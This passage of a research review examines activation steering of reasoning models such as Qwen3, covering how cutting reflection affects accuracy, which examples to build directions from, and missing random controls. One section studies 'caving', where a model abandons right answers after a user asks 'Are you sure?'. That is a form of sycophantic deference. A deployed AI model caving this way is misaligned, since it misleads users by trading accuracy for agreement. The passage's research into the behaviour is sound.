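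|---|---|---|
| N at full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| N at half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| Ban doubt words at the places where N acts | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Ban doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |

Every method lowered accuracy. N at half strength had the best trade-off among the steering methods here, but steering's advantage over asking the model to be brief is modest. On the full GSM8K test, N cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while the prompt cut token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

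### Hard problems lose the most

Average accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes occur. MATH-500 grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. N didn't change accuracy at level 1, but lowered it by 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 points at level 5. Level 5 also had the smallest saving.

Steering can also lower accuracy in larger models. Vitenko fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B to those of three larger Qwen3 models and used it to transfer N to them. On 400 MATH problems, steering with N saved 30 to 35% of tokens and lowered the larger models' accuracy by less than a point, but these models already solved 98 to 99% of the problems. On 128 competition problems, all four models lost accuracy.

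| Model size | Accuracy without steering | Change with steering (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

For the largest model, a loss of 5.6 points means about a third more wrong answers.

On hard problems, more of the model's checks may be necessary. In another test, the software prompted Qwen3-1.7B for an answer at every paragraph break until four in a row agreed. Ending the trace there lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting the model continue. Qwen3-8B lost a similar 3.8 points when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first candidate answer. Letting the model continue while steering with N cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, although the margin of error was again about three points. Steering may therefore shorten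 the end of a trace with less loss of accuracy than stopping it.

An ideal method would remove only the useless checks. Vitenko built a direction from checks that had left a right answer unchanged, but it was almost identical to one built from checks that had corrected a wrong answer (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). On average, the model's state before a useful check is similar to its state before a useless one.

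At each paragraph break, a probe predicted whether a correction would start next, with an AUROC of 0.84. Vitenko used the probe to turn steering off before likely corrections, and compared this with turning steering off equally often at random. Using the probe preserved no more accuracy than random switching and saved fewer tokens (20.1% compared with 29.5%). Only 1.8% of the doubt episodes in unsteered traces turned a wrong answer into a right one, so most of the probe's positive predictions were probably false. Vitenko had also trained the probe on unsteered traces, and steering changes the later hidden states it reads.

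### Does steering produce more right answers?

Some apparent accuracy gains from steering come from a limit on response length. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen away from reflection, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.8% to 78.4%. But they cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. Zhu and colleagues, who allowed far longer responses, measured 84.1% for the same model without steering. The two studies sampled and scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the steered model seems to do worse than the unsteered model does with enough tokens to finish.

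Zhu and colleagues improved this model's accuracy by increasing reflection, while Zhuang and colleagues improved it by reducing reflection. The length limit may also explain this difference, because extra checks help only if the model still reaches an answer before the limit.

A more direct approach is to steer the model towards correct answers. Nwadike and colleagues tried this on their 3-million-parameter model, which solves 71% of its number puzzles. They compared three kinds of direction: the weights of a probe, a difference of means, and a vector trained to make the tokens of a correct answer more likely. In one set of tests on 256 puzzles, the trained vector corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, while the difference of means corrected five and spoiled four. The probe's direction, added at every attention head, corrected three and spoiled seven.

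Steering changed the length of the traces and how often the model wrote BACK, but it didn't consistently improve the answers. Reversing the difference of means didn't help, and adding vectors repeatedly during a trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. A net gain of two puzzles in 256 is less than one percentage point, so these tests could have missed a small benefit but not a large one.

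This isn't very surprising. Researchers add the same vector to every puzzle, so it can't contain the solution to any particular one. Results from a model this small, trained only on puzzles, are also weak evidence about large reasoning models, although Yuan and colleagues saw similarly little improvement when they steered much larger ones.

Some of the directions in this study are based on labels for whether the model can still reach the target without backtracking. The paper's example of such a label is wrong. The paper gives 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as numbers that can't make 425, but 450 − (3 × 50 ÷ 10 + 10) = 425. If the labelling software made similar mistakes, those directions are unreliable. The counts of right and wrong final answers don't depend on the labels.

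### Less caving, but less correction too

Steering a model to keep its right answers may also make it keep its wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. After the model answered, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model answered again. Caving means changing a right answer to a wrong one after this challenge, and correction means changing a wrong answer to a right one. Lee turned off the model's reasoning mode and made it answer the challenge immediately, so the test covers prompted revision without a reasoning trace.

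The steering direction was the model's average hidden state after the challenge when it kept a right answer, minus the average when it gave one up. Adding this direction lowered the rate at which the model gave up right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect in this model.

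The earlier formula for the gain from checking shows why accuracy stayed the same. About a third of the model's first answers were wrong, so the challenge changed accuracy by roughly 0.34 × 13.8 − 0.66 × 6.1, or +0.7 points, before steering and by 0.34 × 1.5, or +0.5 points, with it. An evaluation that measured only caving would have missed the fall in corrections and made steering look like a complete success.

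Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off inside reasoning traces, where raising the model's confidence made it correct fewer wrong answers but also abandon fewer right ones. In both cases, the direction mainly affects how likely the model is to change its answer.

As with useful checks, the difficulty is knowing when to steer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy could rise by 6.9 points if Lee steered it towards keeping its answer only when that answer was right, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance. When Lee instead used a classifier to predict correctness, with an AUROC of 0.81, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

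The trade-off may be weaker when a model can reason at length. Without steering and with up to 1,024 tokens to respond to the challenge, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and caved on 13.6% of its right ones, which raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Lee also trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were short, the same probe helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, but when replies were long, it didn't. This suggests that correction and caving become more separate as the model reasons, so steering against caving might then interfere less with correction. Lee didn't steer Qwen3-4B with long replies, so this is untested.

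### Examples that may not show the behaviour

Many steering methods use marker words to choose the examples from which they compute a direction. Zhuang and colleagues checked 541 places identified by marker words in traces from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. At each place, they cut the trace just before the reflection or change of approach and had the model continue ten times. At 54% of the places, none of the ten continuations showed the behaviour. It appeared in at least eight continuations at only 36 places (6.7%).

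A low score means that the model could easily have written something else at that point, so its hidden state there may contain little sign of the coming reflection, even if the original passage was a real reflection. The average rate was 16.7%, so if a signal δ is present only when the model is committed to reflecting, the average over all 541 places contains about 0.17 · δ, compared with about 0.9 · δ for the 36 reliable places.

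To fix this, Zhuang and colleagues used only those 36 places. They also removed the part of the direction that lies along the main differences between the questions, such as their topic. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Examples used for the direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| All 541 places | 42.6% |
| 36 random places (average of five sets) | 42.5% |
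| The 36 reliable places | 49.6% |
| The 36 reliable places, question content removed | 50.4% |

Choosing reliable places clearly helps. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the full method reached 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for SEAL, which uses all the places. The gain is probably a little overstated, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off of eight out of ten on MATH-500 itself.

The random sets also cast doubt on the explanation. The researchers scale every direction to the same length, so a weak signal is a problem only if it is small relative to the noise. An average over 36 places should contain almost four times as much noise as an average over 541, because √(541/36) ≈ 3.9. Yet 36 random places worked as well as all 541, so noise doesn't seem to be the main problem. The reliable places may differ in some other way, for example because more of them come right after an answer. Filtering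 would then change what the direction represents, as well as making it clearer.

### Too much force, bad timing and missing controls

Stronger steering doesn't always strengthen the intended effect. When Hu and colleagues removed 70% of the component along their direction, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 29.6% fewer tokens on MATH-500. When they removed all of it, the saving fell to 26.5%, accuracy also fell, and 1.1% of responses got stuck in repetition. Part of the problem is that later layers can amplify a change. Changes made at 43 of the 44 layers the team tested had grown by the last layer.

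Counting marker words can also make damage from steering look like increased reflection. When Vitenko subtracted N at full strength, the average response more than tripled in length and gained 195 doubt paragraphs, but 55% of the responses reached the token limit and accuracy fell by five points.

Accuracy also depends on when steering starts. Cheng and colleagues reduced Olmo 3's loss of accuracy by waiting 5,000 tokens before steering. Vitenko waits only 256 tokens, which may not protect the early steps of a hard problem.

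Many experiments also lack a comparison with random directions. Ward and colleagues found that random noise slightly increased backtracking in a distilled model, and Lee found that random directions changed caving and correction together in Qwen3-8B. Hu and colleagues report no steering run with a random direction. Zhuang and colleagues use random sets of examples as controls, which test something else.

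This omission matters most when researchers claim to have increased reflection. In Vitenko's tests, random directions made responses up to 19% longer and almost never shorter, so a longer trace is weak evidence that a direction represents rechecking. A large reduction in length is much less likely to happen by chance. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a model disturbed by steering may interrupt itself and start again, so some of the extra corrections in a steered trace may come from the model recovering from the steering.
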